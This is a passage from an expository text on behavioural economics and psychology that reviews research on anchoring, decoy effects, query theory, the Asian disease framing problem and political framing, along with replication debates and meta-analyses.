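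If that is right, the first anchor should count for more than later ones. In another experiment, 44 students priced three different noises, each after a question about a different sum. Half were asked about 10, 50 and 90 cents in that order, and the rest in reverse order. By the last noise, everyone had considered the same three sums. Those who had started at 10 cents asked for 45 cents for that noise, even though they had just been asked about 90, while those who had started at 90 asked for 63. If people had treated the sums as information about the noise, they would have had no reason to favour the first one.

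The prices people set first can distort their later prices, even without any difference in anchors. In an experiment with longer noises and higher payments, some people priced the shortest noise first and the longest last, and others did the opposite. Both groups started with fairly similar prices and adjusted up or down from there, and by the third noise their prices were far apart. The average price for a ten-minute noise was $7.15 when people priced it last and $5.16 when they priced it first.

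These prices would do well on some of the tests for a well-formed opinion, because they stay stable when the questions are repeated and are consistent with one another. They fail only when someone compares people who started from different numbers, which a seller or pollster seldom does. They support Fazio's suggestion that people remember a judgment they have constructed, along with whatever biased it.

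The anchor may not have changed how much people disliked the noise. After the experiment with longer noises, Ariely and colleagues asked participants to rank the noise among other annoyances, such as missing a bus or discovering that the milk had gone off. The anchor made no difference to the ranking. Perhaps people already had a settled preference about the noise compared with other things, and only the conversion into dollars was arbitrary.

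The same researchers went further in *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2005), which challenges the assumption that people know their own tastes. They asked some students whether they would pay to attend a poetry reading by one of their professors, and others whether they would attend if someone paid them. Those asked about paying were later much more willing to attend for free. When they named prices, they offered more for a longer reading, while the other students demanded more for a longer one. The opening question seems to have affected whether students saw the reading as a treat or a chore, and not just the price they put on it.

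### Weaker results when others tried it

Other researchers have had trouble repeating these results. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012), in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, ran a similar experiment with everyday products at the University of California, Los Angeles. Among 78 students who said what they would pay, the correlation between anchor and price was close to zero for every product. Those with the highest anchors offered $28 for a cordless keyboard, and those with the lowest offered $31. Among 79 students who named selling prices, only a financial calculator showed a clear effect. The researchers also found no effect of anchors on prices for simple lotteries, where earlier studies had found strong effects.

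These experiments differed from the original in that the students were mostly undergraduates, they were in a laboratory instead of a classroom, and their anchors came from a computer instead of their social security numbers. Fudenberg and colleagues accept that such changes might explain the difference in results, but say that if so, the effect isn't very robust. They did not test noises, but Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014) did in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, and found a weaker effect than in the original experiment.

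Maniadis and colleagues also explain why a striking first result deserves caution. Let π be the chance, before anyone runs a study, that an effect is real. Let p be the study's power, which is the chance that it detects the effect if there is one, and α the chance of a positive result if there isn't. After one positive result, the chance that the effect is real is

πp / (πp + (1 − π)α).

Suppose the prior probability π is 10%, power is 80% and α is 5%. The chance that a significant result reflects a real effect is then 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.045), or 64%, well below what most readers would assume. One successful replication with the same power and α raises it to 97%, and one failed replication lowers it to 27%.

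Those figures understate the evidence from Ariely and colleagues, who reported six experiments, most with much stronger statistical evidence than the 5% threshold requires. The effect on prices is probably real in some settings, but the threefold difference they found using social security numbers is a poor guide to its usual size. Anchoring of factual estimates has a better record. For example, people who watch a wheel of fortune stop at a high number still give higher guesses of how many African countries belong to the United Nations.

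### An inferior third option

A seller can influence a choice by adding another product, without mentioning a number. Suppose Marta is looking for a flat and cares only about the rent and her journey to work.

| | Monthly rent | Journey to work |
|---|---|---|
| Flat A | $1,400 | 20 minutes |
| Flat B | $1,000 | 40 minutes |
| Flat C | $1,450 | 25 minutes |

Flat A is closer to work and flat B is cheaper, so she has to decide what twenty minutes each way is worth to her. Flat C costs more than A and is further from work, so nobody with these priorities has a reason to choose it. But its journey is shorter than B's, so it isn't worse than B in every way.

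If Marta prefers B to A, then u(B) is greater than u(A), and adding flat C changes neither number. She might switch to C if she liked it best, but she has no reason to switch to A. The same goes for everyone else, so adding an option should never increase the share of people who choose an existing one. Economists call this principle regularity.

In 1982 Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto found that people violate it. They gave students choices between products such as beers, cars and restaurants, with and without an option that was inferior to only one of the others. Adding this inferior option, or decoy, raised the share of the option that beat it by about nine percentage points on average, an increase known as the attraction effect. If 50 people in 100 had picked flat A, about 59 would pick it once C was added, even though almost nobody wants C.

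A renter can have a sensible reason to react this way. If Marta knows nothing about the local market, she can learn from flat C that $1,400 is not a bad price for a short journey. That explanation doesn't work as well for someone who already has all the relevant facts. For her, C may just provide an easy reason to choose A, which is obviously better than C, though she can't say whether it is better than B.

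Two papers from 2014 cast doubt on how often this effect occurs outside the laboratory. Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin argued that it may be confined to products that experimenters describe entirely in numbers, like the flats in the table. It usually did not occur when people tasted a drink, or when even one feature appeared as a picture, such as a photograph of a hotel room next to its price. Sybil Yang and Michael Lynn made 91 attempts to produce the effect, many with pictures or verbal descriptions, and found a reliable effect in only 11.

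Huber, Payne and Puto replied that the effect has known limits. People must notice that the decoy is inferior, which is easy with $1,400 and $1,450 but harder with two photographs of hotel rooms. They must also not already have a strong preference between the main options. Someone who can't bear commuting will take flat A with or without C. We would expect this second condition if the effect works on unformed preferences, but it can also be used to excuse almost any failed replication unless researchers measure people's preferences before adding the decoy.

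### How the order of thoughts changes a value

Query theory is a more detailed account of how people arrive at different values for the same thing. Eric Johnson, Gerald Häubl and Anat Keinan proposed it in 2007 to explain why owners ask more for an object than other people will give up to get it, which economists call the endowment effect. In a typical experiment, half the participants receive a coffee mug, and they ask at least twice as much to part with it as the others would give up to get one.

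On this theory, people decide what a mug is worth by asking themselves a series of questions and recalling answers from memory. An owner first asks "Why should I keep it?" and then "What could I do with the money?" Someone without a mug asks the same questions in the opposite order. Recalling the first set of reasons makes it harder to recall the second, an effect psychologists call output interference. If both people knew the same five reasons of each kind, the owner might recall four for the mug and two for the money, while the other person might recall the reverse. They would then value the mug differently even though they had the same reasons in memory.

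Johnson and colleagues had people list their thoughts as they decided on a price for a mug. Owners and non-owners listed different thoughts, and the lists predicted their prices. The reasons may have come after the answer, as in Zaller and Feldman's survey, so the researchers controlled the order of the thoughts. When owners thought first about the money and non-owners thought first about the mug, the endowment effect disappeared. Changing which question came first also produced a similar price gap among people who owned nothing.

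This is close to Zaller and Feldman's model, in which people answer from whatever considerations come to mind. In query theory, the situation can also determine the order in which those considerations come to mind, and early thoughts suppress later ones. The theory could also apply to the attraction effect. Seeing flat C prompts Marta to think about what makes A better, and by the time she gets to B's advantages, she may have trouble thinking of many. The theory is less useful for explaining preference reversals, where people can see the prize and the odds the whole time and don't have to recall them.

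### Whether practice reveals a preference

Despite the results of his experiments with Grether, Plott argued in 1996 that people have stable preferences but need practice to find out what they are and how to act on them. He called this the discovered preference hypothesis. On this view, people's first answers in an unfamiliar task are impulsive and partly random. With repetition, feedback and something to gain, their choices come to reflect what they want. In time, they also learn to take account of how sensibly other people are behaving. If he is right, most of the experiments in this section measured choices people made at the impulsive stage.

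Some evidence from practised traders supports him. The economist John List gave people at a sports-card show one of two collectibles of similar value, picked at random, and then offered to swap it for the other. About half should have accepted, since about half would have received the one they liked less. Nearly half of the professional dealers swapped, but less than a quarter of the ordinary visitors did. List later tested anchoring outside the laboratory with Jonathan Alevy and Craig Landry, in *Field Experiments on Anchoring of Economic Valuations*. They found that an arbitrary number affected some consumers who were new to the situation, but found no evidence that it affected experienced ones.

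People who trade often may have been less prone to these effects from the start, and stayed in the business for that reason. Comparing dealers with visitors therefore can't show whether trading experience reduces the effects. Experiments that assign people to practise avoid this problem, but their results are mixed.

In *The preference reversal phenomenon*, Cox and Grether (1996) tested the effects of repetition, feedback and incentives, using auctions as well as individual decisions. Collins and James report that reversals became less common. The auctions matter because the pricing procedure in many earlier experiments may have caused some of the reversals. Fudenberg and colleagues point out that this procedure rewards honest prices from people who are neutral towards risk, but not from everyone. It can't explain all the reversals, though, because students also reversed in the first experiment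 of 1971, which did not use it.

Fewer reversals would support Plott's view if people were learning what the bets were worth to them, but they may have been learning what other people paid. Ariely and colleagues note that bidders in Cox and Grether's auctions moved their bids towards the market price. To see where this process leads, they auctioned the unpleasant noise to groups of six to eight students. In each round, the three lowest bidders had to listen, and each was paid the fourth-lowest bid. Everyone in a group had first considered the same sum, either 10 cents or a dollar.

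Over nine rounds, bids within a group became more alike, but groups that had started from different sums got no closer to each other. The average payment for listening was 8 cents in the groups that had considered 10 cents and 59 cents in those that had considered a dollar. Prices in each market settled down, much as the discovered preference hypothesis predicts, but at a level that depended on the arbitrary sum the experimenters had chosen.

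Nine rounds in 25 minutes give people much less experience than a career in sports cards, and a longer test with people from both kinds of group in one market might have turned out differently. The seven dealers in the Las Vegas game had far more practice with gambling than any student, but Lichtenstein and Slovic did not report the dealers' results separately.

Practice probably helps most when people make the same choice often and soon learn how it turned out. Few of the decisions Slovic had in mind are like that. A patient usually chooses a surgical treatment once and never finds out how the alternative would have gone. Marta will also vote on the land value tax only once, so even if Plott is right that she has a preference to discover, she may not get enough practice to discover it.

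## The disease problem, one choice in two wordings

Governments also get little practice at fighting a new disease. The best-known experiment on framing, by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, involved a decision about how to fight one. They changed only the words that described the outcomes, and used no anchors or decoys.

In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) gave short questionnaires to students at Stanford University and the University of British Columbia. The students had to imagine that the United States was preparing for an unusual Asian disease expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes to fight it. They were told to assume that the scientific estimates of the results were exact. One group of 152 students chose between programmes A and B, and another 155 chose between C and D.

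| Programme | Result | Share choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| A | 200 people will be saved | 72% |
| B | 1/3 chance that 600 people will be saved, 2/3 chance that nobody will be | 28% |
| C | 400 people will die | 22% |
| D | 1/3 chance that nobody will die, 2/3 chance that 600 people will | 78% |

If 200 of the 600 people survive, the other 400 die, so A and C are the same programme. B and D are also the same. The two versions are therefore equivalence frames.

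A student could reasonably choose either programme. On average, 200 people (1/3 × 600) survive under both. Someone who wants to be sure of saving some people will take the certain option, and someone who wants a chance of saving everyone will gamble, but neither has a reason to switch when the wording changes. Since 72% chose the certain option in one version and 22% in the other, then assuming the groups were otherwise alike, at least half the students would have answered differently if they had read the other version. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

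### Why people gamble to avoid deaths

Tversky and Kahneman explained the result with prospect theory, which they had published in 1979. In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point. The word "saved" suggests a reference point of 600 deaths, so each survivor counts as a gain, while "die" suggests a reference point of no deaths, so each death counts as a loss.

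The theory also holds that each additional gain or loss matters less than the one before. For example, the difference between winning $10 and $20 feels bigger than that between winning $110 and $120. Tversky and Kahneman put this into a formula in 1992. *A Systematic Review of Risky-Choice Framing Effects* (Kühberger, 2023) gives the formula with their median estimates: a gain of x has the value x^0.88, and a loss of x has the value −2.25 × x^0.88.

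If people take the probabilities at face value, the two gains are worth:

- **A, 200 saved for certain:** 200^0.88 ≈ 106
- **B, a 1/3 chance of saving 600:** 1/3 × 600^0.88 ≈ 93

The certain gain is worth more, so people should choose A. Leaving out the factor of 2.25 for the moment, the two losses weigh:

- **C, 400 deaths for certain:** 400^0.88 ≈ 195
- **D, a 2/3 chance of 600 deaths:** 2/3 × 600^0.88 ≈ 186

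The gamble now feels like the smaller loss, so people should choose D. Putting the 2.25 back raises the losses to about 439 and 418 but doesn't change their order. That factor represents loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more strongly than gains of the same size. The predicted choices depend on the exponent being less than 1, not on loss aversion. With an exponent of exactly 1, the options would tie at 200 each in the first version and 400 each in the second.

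The full theory replaces the probabilities with decision weights. Tversky and Kahneman think people give moderate and high probabilities too little weight. This makes the gamble less attractive when people could gain from it and less frightening when they could lose, so it strengthens both preferences.

The theory predicts which option people will prefer, but not how many of them will choose it. Taken literally, it implies that everyone would choose A in the first version and D in the second. Kühberger points out that about a quarter of people don't, and that the theory has no model of error to account for them. By the theory's calculation, the certain gain is about 14% better than the gamble, but the certain loss is only 5% worse. Yet the students preferred the gamble in the second version by a slightly larger margin than they preferred certainty in the first.

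### Smaller in later studies, but reliable

The disease problem has replicated much better than price anchoring. Researchers usually report the size of the effect as Cohen's d, which expresses the difference between two groups in standard deviations. Kühberger equates a d of 0.60 with 36% of one group choosing an option and 64% of the other.

His own 1998 meta-analysis combined more than 200 results from about 30,000 participants and found an average d of 0.31. In 2018, he and Steiger repeated and extended it, corrected for publication bias (the tendency of journals to favor positive results), and got 0.52. Such corrections normally lower an estimate, so Kühberger concludes that this literature has no publication bias. That conclusion seems premature, because the later analysis also included newer studies, which may have raised the estimate.

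The 2014 Many Labs project is better evidence because it counted the results from all its laboratories, whether or not they found an effect. It found an effect of d = 0.60, and a later survey of more than 100,000 people in 49 countries found one of about the same size.

The original study found a difference of 50 percentage points between the two wordings. In more than 40 studies of similar problems, 63% of people chose the certain option when it was worded as a gain and 41% when it was worded as a loss, a difference of 22 points. DeKay and colleagues (2022) varied almost everything about the problem, including the probabilities, the layout and whether people, animals, crops or money were at risk. The effect appeared under nearly all these conditions and averaged 26 points. It is therefore clearly real, but typically about half as large as in the original study. McDonald et al. (2021) combined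 146 experiments on moral judgments more generally and found an effect size of d = 0.50 when different people read each wording, but also evidence of publication bias.

Wording matters less for some other tasks. Health campaigns, for example, can stress the benefits of having a test or the dangers of skipping it, and in meta-analyses this choice makes very little difference. In a meta-analysis of 25 studies about food, positive wording had a large effect on people's attitudes (d = 0.82) but almost none on their intentions (d = 0.05).

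### Does "200" mean "at least 200"?

David Mandel argues that the two versions of the disease problem don't mean the same thing in ordinary English. People may take "200 people will be saved" to mean that at least 200 will be, just as someone who says she has $20 for a taxi may have more. Programme A could then save more than 200, which makes it better than B. If people also take "400 people will die" to mean at least 400, programme C could be worse than D. Choosing A in one version and D in the other would then be sensible.

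Mandel tested this by adding the word "exactly". With the original wording, 58% of participants chose the certain gain and 26% chose the certain loss. With "exactly", the figures were 59% and 43%, so the difference fell from 32 points to 16. But only about 38 people read each version, so a drop of that size could easily have been chance.

Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson (2013), in *Exactly*, repeated the experiment with about 98 people per version and still found a strong framing effect with the word "exactly" added. Their colleague Uri Simonsohn already used "exactly" when he ran the problem in his classes each year. Over two years, 63% of his students chose the certain option when it was worded as saving 200 people, and 25% chose it when it was worded as letting 400 die. Mandel welcomed the replication but published a separate reply to it.

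In another experiment, Mandel found the usual effect among people who took the numbers as minimums but not among those who took them as exact. Reyna, Roue and colleagues (2025), in *High in Numeracy, High in Reflection, but Still Irrationally Biased*, cite a 2016 study in which people who considered the versions equivalent still showed the effect. People's reports of how they read the numbers may also be unreliable, since they may settle on whichever reading justifies their choice. Framing also affects choices between bets that pay a stated sum of money, which people are unlikely to read as "at least" that sum. Mandel's explanation may account for some people's answers, but probably not for most of the effect.

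Kühberger raised a related objection, which experiments have supported better. Programme A's description mentions the 200 people who will be saved but not the other 400, while B's description gives both possible outcomes. When he added to A's description in 1995 that 400 people would not be saved, the framing effect disappeared. It also disappeared when researchers left out the part of the gamble in which nobody is saved.

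Prospect theory doesn't easily explain this, because an outcome in which nobody is saved is a gain of zero and adds nothing to the gamble's value whether or not the description mentions it. Valerie Reyna and Charles Brainerd's fuzzy-trace theory explains it better. They argue that people reduce the numbers to a simple gist. Programme A saves some people, while B saves some people or nobody, so A sounds better. Under C some people die, while under D some people die or nobody does, so D sounds better. If the gamble's description leaves out "nobody", both options have the same gist and people have no reason to prefer either.

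The calculation with the exponent of 0.88 may therefore give the right answer for the wrong reason. Either way, people are responding to the description, since anyone can work out the missing 400 by subtraction.

### What a choice of words can tell the listener

Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie object that two wordings can be logically equivalent but still give a listener different information, because speakers have reasons for choosing one over the other. In one of their experiments, participants had a full cup of water and an empty one, and poured water from one to the other until both were half full. They were more likely to hand over the cup that had started full when the experimenter asked for "a half-empty cup" than when the request was for "a half-full cup".

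Speakers also choose words that match their opinions. An earlier study had found that people gave a research team a bigger budget after reading that 30 of its 50 projects had succeeded than after reading that 20 had failed. Sher and McKenzie asked other people to describe the record of a strong or a weak team, and those describing a strong team were more likely to mention successes. A manager who gives more money after reading about successes may therefore be responding sensibly to a hint that the team is strong. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues call such hints information leakage in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* (2025).

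In 2017, Leong and colleagues tested whether these inferences alone can produce a framing effect. People rated a basketball player as more valuable if they read that he had made 40% of his shots than if they read that he had missed 60%. A second group guessed how well a typical player shoots, and guessed lower after reading the "made" version. A third group saw both figures for the player, along with one guess from the second group. They rated him higher when the guess came from someone who had read "made", although their own description of him favoured neither wording.

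In a second experiment, people who knew a lot about basketball were much less affected by the wording of a basketball problem. They presumably already knew how well a typical player shoots, so they learned little from the wording. But they were just as affected as everyone else by the wording of a medical problem.

This explanation works well for how people rate a single player or treatment, but it is much weaker for the disease problem. If an official says "saved" because she is optimistic, she sounds optimistic about both A and B. McKenzie and colleagues admit that nobody has established why her choice of word would favour the certain option over the gamble.

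A reference point can affect choices even when no speaker is there to give hints. Marsh and Kacelnik trained starlings to expect either one food pellet or seven, then had them choose between a key that always gave four pellets and one that gave two or six with equal chance. The birds' choices depended on whether four pellets was more or less than they expected, and resembled those of people in framing experiments. But the starlings experienced real gains and losses, so the experiment doesn't show how people read a questionnaire.

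### Whether thinking harder helps

People don't seem to fall for the wording just because they answer too quickly. In *Deep Thoughts and Shallow Frames*, LeBoeuf and Shafir (2003) gave people one version of each of several problems, asked half of them to justify their choices, and measured how much each person likes to think things through. People who had to justify their choices were no less susceptible to framing, and neither were people who like to think things through.

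However, LeBoeuf and Shafir found that people who like to think were more consistent than others when they saw both versions of a problem. Thinking seems to help once people can compare the two versions, because someone who reads only about 200 people being saved has no particular reason to restate the problem in terms of deaths. Kühberger's review found some studies in which time pressure increased the framing effect or deliberation reduced it, but it also found that the effect was not consistently related to thinking style and that skill with numbers made little difference.

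Reyna and colleagues tested 648 students and 259 certified public accountants, who had an average of 11 years' experience and should be especially hard to fool. Everyone answered one disease problem and one business problem, with one framed as a gain and the other as a loss. The instructions stressed that all the numbers were exact.

Both groups showed the framing effect, and the accountants showed it even on the business problem, despite their business experience. Participants also took a short test of puzzles that each had a tempting wrong answer. Students who scored higher on it showed a larger framing effect. The results were less consistent for accountants, but high scorers in both groups still showed a clear effect.

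This is consistent with the basketball study, where a fan knows a fact that makes the wording uninformative. An accountant can calculate that the two programmes save the same number of people on average, but that doesn't tell her which to choose.

McKenzie and colleagues also gave people both versions of a slightly modified disease problem, one after the other. Among the 53% of participants who passed a fairly difficult comprehension question, 71% chose the certain option in the gain version and 55% chose it in the loss version. About 20% of this group switched from the certain option in the gain version to the risky one in the loss version, as framing predicts. The 16-point difference is smaller than is usual when different people read each version. Some people may have noticed that the problems were the same and corrected themselves. Others may just have repeated their first answer, much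 as people who had priced an unpleasant noise stayed consistent with an arbitrary first price.

Kahneman and Tversky reported in 1984 that people who contradict themselves are typically puzzled and want to be consistent, but they gave no figures. In 1993, Deborah Frisch found that among people who had shown the framing effect on the disease problem, 69% in one experiment and 47% in another said the two versions should be treated the same. In McKenzie and colleagues' experiment, people who had contradicted themselves tended to think it reasonable to respond differently to the two versions. Arguments for and against consistency barely changed their ratings.

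### Choosing without a preference

McKenzie and colleagues think these people may have a point. The usual argument that framing effects are irrational relies on the economists' assumption that preferences are complete. But someone may have no ranking of the two programmes. She may want both the certainty of saving some people and a chance of saving everyone, without having decided which matters more.

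Suppose Marta can't choose between A and B, and the pollster improves A so that it saves 201 people. If she had been exactly indifferent, the extra life would make her prefer A, but if she has no preference, she may still be unable to choose. In that case, the wording could lead her to pick either option without making her choose one she thinks is worse.

Inconsistent choices can still lose people money when combined, as they did with preference reversals. Tversky and Kahneman gave 150 people two decisions to make together. The first was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of winning $1,000. The second was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. The sure gain and the gamble on the loss were chosen together by 73% of people.

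Together, those choices give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The opposite choices give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better whether you win or lose. Only 3% of people chose the better combination. When Tversky and Kahneman showed the combined bets to another 86 people, all chose the better one. McKenzie and colleagues accept that such combinations can reveal errors, but doubt they often arise outside the laboratory.

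The disease problem shows that people can construct a preference from the wording of a question even when they have all the relevant numbers. Both versions give them real considerations, and the wording affects which seems more important. This differs from the Public Affairs Act, where many people guessed what the act did from its name.

But almost nobody has a prior view on which programme to use against an invented disease, so the problem can't be used to test whether people with well-formed preferences would resist the wording. Even the physicians and accountants, despite their expertise, hadn't already made this choice. The effect also doesn't show that people have no settled values about human life. Nearly everyone would presumably prefer fewer deaths, but the two programmes lead to the same number on average, so that preference gives no reason to choose one over the other.

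The basketball study comes closer to a test, since people who knew more about the subject were less affected by the wording. Kühberger also cites evidence that framing matters less, or not at all, once people have tried a product rather than only read about it. Both results fit the idea that less formed preferences are easier to move. But in both cases the people who were less affected also had more information, so they may just have had less to learn from the wording.

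## Political frames, alone and in competition

The two wordings of the disease problem described the same outcomes, but reporters can also choose which aspect of an event to cover. When the Ku Klux Klan, an American white supremacist group, held a rally in Ohio, one local television story treated it mainly as a matter of free speech and another as a threat to public order. Nelson, Clawson and Oxley (1997), in *Media Framing of a Civil Liberties Conflict and Its Effect on Tolerance*, showed each participant one of these stories and then asked how much they would tolerate the Klan's rallies and speeches. People who had watched the free speech story were more tolerant. The same thing happened in a second experiment, where people read the news on a simulated electronic service.

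These emphasis frames can have large effects. *The Structure of Political Argument and the Logic of Issue Framing* (Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault, 2004) reported a survey experiment about whether a hate group should have the right to hold a rally. When the question stressed free speech, 85% of people were in favour, compared with 45% when it stressed public safety.

### More weight for an old consideration

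Almost everyone already knows that free speech matters and that rallies can turn violent, so it isn't obvious what the stories added. Nelson and colleagues found that the frames changed how important people said public order was. The sampling model of survey answers suggests that a story about free speech might also make that idea come to mind more readily, but the frames made no difference to how readily people thought of free speech or public order.

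This fits a simple formula that researchers often use for attitudes:

attitude = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …

Each v is how good or bad a policy looks on one consideration, and each w is the weight the person gives that consideration. Suppose Marta rates a Klan rally +4 for free speech and −4 for public order. If she weights them equally, her attitude is 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 4 = 0. After a story about free speech, she might give free speech a weight of 0.6 and public order 0.4, which makes her attitude 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 4 = 0.8. After a story about public order, the weights swap and her attitude is −0.8. Neither story changes her views about what the rally would do for speech or order.

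New information changes the v's instead. If Marta learns that the police have handled ten such rallies without an arrest, she might change her rating for public order from −4 to −1. With equal weights, her attitude is then 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 1 = 1.5.

The evidence for this account is weaker than the evidence for the effect. People rated the importance of public order after seeing the story, so they may have been justifying a decision they had already made, as respondents to Zaller and Feldman's survey may also have done. The stories may also have informed people, in addition to shifting their priorities. Viewers who see footage of a police line, for example, learn something about how dangerous a rally is. Thomas Leeper and Rune Slothuus tried to separate the effects of information and emphasis in a 2015 working paper, *Can Citizens Be Framed?*, and concluded that information changes opinions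 more.

New facts should have the most effect on people who know least, but a frame that only changes weights might have little effect on someone who has never thought about either consideration. *Framing Theory*, a 2007 review by the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman, cites some studies that found larger framing effects among less knowledgeable people and others that found the opposite. Chong and Druckman suggest that knowledge helps people see why the consideration in a frame is relevant, but that knowledgeable people are also more likely to have an opinion already, which makes them harder to move. A study that measures knowledge but not prior opinions can't separate these two effects.

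### Strong and weak frames in the same debate

Marta would seldom hear only one side of a real political fight. Sniderman and Theriault argued that most framing experiments had left this out, and they gave some people both frames. These people were more likely than others to take the side that fitted their own values. Someone who cared most about liberty could favour the rally even after a reminder about safety, because she had also heard the argument about liberty.

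Chong and Druckman studied competition in more detail in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007). One of their issues was again a rally by an extremist group. The other was a proposal to limit urban growth. They first had other people rate possible arguments, which gave them a strong and a weak frame for each side of the growth debate:

| | Strong | Weak |
|---|---|---|
| For limiting growth | It protects open space | It builds closer communities |
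| Against limiting growth | It makes housing more expensive | Voters don't know enough to decide such matters |

Some of the adults and students then read one frame, once or twice. Others read a frame from each side, either equally strong or one strong and one weak, and sometimes with one side repeated. A control group read only a description of the proposal.

The quality of the frames mattered more than how often people saw them. A strong frame by itself moved opinion towards its side, and a weak one had little effect. When people read a strong frame from each side, average opinion stayed close to that of the control group. When they read a strong frame from one side and a weak one from the other, opinion moved towards the strong frame's side. Repeating the weak frame didn't change this, and in some conditions it seemed to leave people further from its side than if they had never read it.

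If half the readers care mainly about open space and the other half about house prices, two strong frames could push the halves in opposite directions and cancel out in the average. Sniderman and Theriault's result suggests that this happens. We can't tell from the average alone whether the frames pushed readers in opposite directions or moved nobody.

Chong and Druckman had a separate group rate the strength of the frames beforehand, so it isn't true by definition that strong frames win. But the ratings measure only how compelling people find an argument, not why. Chong and Druckman warn against treating strong frames as better arguments, since an exaggeration or a lie that plays on people's fears can be strong too. Competition between frames therefore protects people from weak arguments and from hearing only one side, but it doesn't guarantee that the sounder side wins.

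### When the other side comes later

In a campaign, people may hear one side weeks before the other. Chong and Druckman tested the effect of this delay in *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010). One experiment was about the Patriot Act, which expanded the American government's surveillance powers after the attacks of September 11, 2001. A frame about terrorism favoured the law, and a frame about civil liberties counted against it. Some people read both in the same session, while others read them about ten days apart.

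When people read opposing frames together, the frames again cancelled each other out. When they read the frames days or weeks apart, most gave more weight to the later one, because the effect of the earlier one had faded. Two people could therefore read the same arguments in a different order and end up on different sides.

Some people instead kept to the side they had heard first. To find out why, the researchers gave people different tasks as they read. Some judged how dynamic the language was, which doesn't require an opinion about the law. Others said how far each statement raised or lowered their support for the law. Those who evaluated the law as they read had more stable opinions and gave more weight to the earlier frame.

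This fits Hastie and Park's idea of a running judgment. People who had formed an opinion from the first frame could use that opinion to assess the second, while the others had to rely on what they remembered, mostly the recent frame.

The study also provides better evidence than usual that forming an opinion makes people harder to sway, because the researchers chose which participants would form one early.

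But the people who held firm had not necessarily reached a better opinion. The experimenters determined which frame they read first, and many would presumably have defended the opposite view if the order had been reversed. They stayed consistent with an arbitrary starting point, as people did when they set a price for listening to an unpleasant noise.

The best time for a campaign to answer an opponent depends on the audience. In *Counter-Framing Effects*, Chong and Druckman ran another experiment over time and found that people motivated to form strong opinions from an initial frame tend to defend them against later frames, at least under some conditions. A late reply may work well on people who form opinions only when asked, but it may not sway people who make up their minds early.

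### Conversation with people who read something else

People can also hear a rival frame from a friend. In *Framing and Deliberation*, Druckman and Kjersten Nelson (2003) gave people one of two versions of an article about a campaign finance reform proposal. One version stressed that limits on political spending would restrict free speech, and the other that they would reduce the power of special interests. Some people gave their opinions straight away. Others first discussed the issue in small groups, where either everyone had read the same version or some had read each.

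The articles shifted the opinions of people who didn't talk to anyone and of people in groups where everyone had read the same version, so conversation alone didn't prevent the framing effect. The effect disappeared in groups whose members had read different versions.

Outside the laboratory, people choose whom they talk to. If Marta's friends watch the same news as she does, her conversations will resemble those in the groups where everyone had the same version. The mixed groups show what happens when people hear the other side, but not how often they hear it in everyday life.

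### Who is speaking

Marta might also discount a frame because of its source. Druckman (2001), in *On the Limits of Framing Effects*, attributed the same frames to different sources. In one experiment, frames about a Klan rally came from either the *New York Times* or the *National Enquirer*, a tabloid known for celebrity gossip. In another, frames about government help for the poor came from either Colin Powell, a widely respected former general, or Jerry Springer, who hosted a rowdy television talk show. Only the frames attributed to the *Times* and Powell affected people's opinions.

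The readers saw much the same argument whether it came from Powell or Springer, and both men could remind people of the cost of welfare equally well. The result is therefore hard to explain if a frame works just by bringing an idea to mind. It makes more sense if people treat the choice of emphasis as advice about what matters and consider whether the source is credible.

The credibility of a frame's source can depend on the audience. In *Who Said What?*, Hartman and Weber (2009) proposed that it matters whether the source shares the audience's identity. Their results suggest that it does, although the evidence was mixed when people read competing frames at the same time.

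On a heated public issue, people's party loyalties may matter more than the frame. Bechtel and colleagues (2015), in *Reality Bites*, ran a survey experiment during a highly politicised Swiss referendum on immigration, giving voters issue frames and cues about where the parties stood. Voters moved closer to the position of the party they already supported, whichever side the frame or cue favoured. A frame against the proposal could therefore strengthen support for it among people whose party was in favour.

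This is what we would expect if well-formed opinions are hard to move in a chosen direction. But the Swiss voters, who had firmer views than people in a typical experiment, had also heard both sides for weeks before the researchers contacted them. Either their settled opinions or their repeated exposure to the frames could explain why the frames had little effect.

### How long the effects last

Most framing experiments measure opinions within minutes. When Druckman and Nelson contacted their participants again about ten days later, the effect of the articles had disappeared. In *Getting Real*, Sophie Lecheler and Claes de Vreese (2011) gave 625 people a news story about an economic issue in the European Union and measured their opinions again at intervals of up to two weeks. They found more lasting effects, which they describe as surprisingly persistent.

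The effects were largest and lasted longest among people with moderate political knowledge. They faded quickly among those who knew very little and those who knew a lot. Perhaps people with little knowledge have nothing to connect the frame to and soon forget it, while experts have too many other considerations for one story to matter for long. These results don't fit a simple rule that the less people know, the easier they are to move.

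An effect that fades in ten days may still matter. A frame introduced on the eve of a referendum only has to last until the polls close, and a pollster who calls an hour after the evening news will record whatever effect the broadcast had. When a decision is months away, how long an effect lasts matters more than its initial size, and a speaker may need to keep repeating the message.

### The average size

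*Real, but Limited* (Amsalem and Zoizner, 2020) combined 138 experiments on political framing. Overall, framing had medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions but negligible effects on behaviour. Effects were small in the more realistic studies where frames competed.

A medium effect is conventionally about half a standard deviation, and a small one about a fifth. On an issue that divides the public evenly, a medium effect is roughly the difference between 40% and 60% support in two groups that heard opposite frames. A small effect is the difference between 46% and 54%. The 40-point gap in the survey about a hate group's rally is therefore unusually large.

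The result for behaviour calls for caution because an attitude can change a lot without changing what someone does. Marta may become more favourable to the land tax but never get around to writing to her representative. Voting takes less extra effort once she is at the polling station, so a small change in attitude could matter more there.

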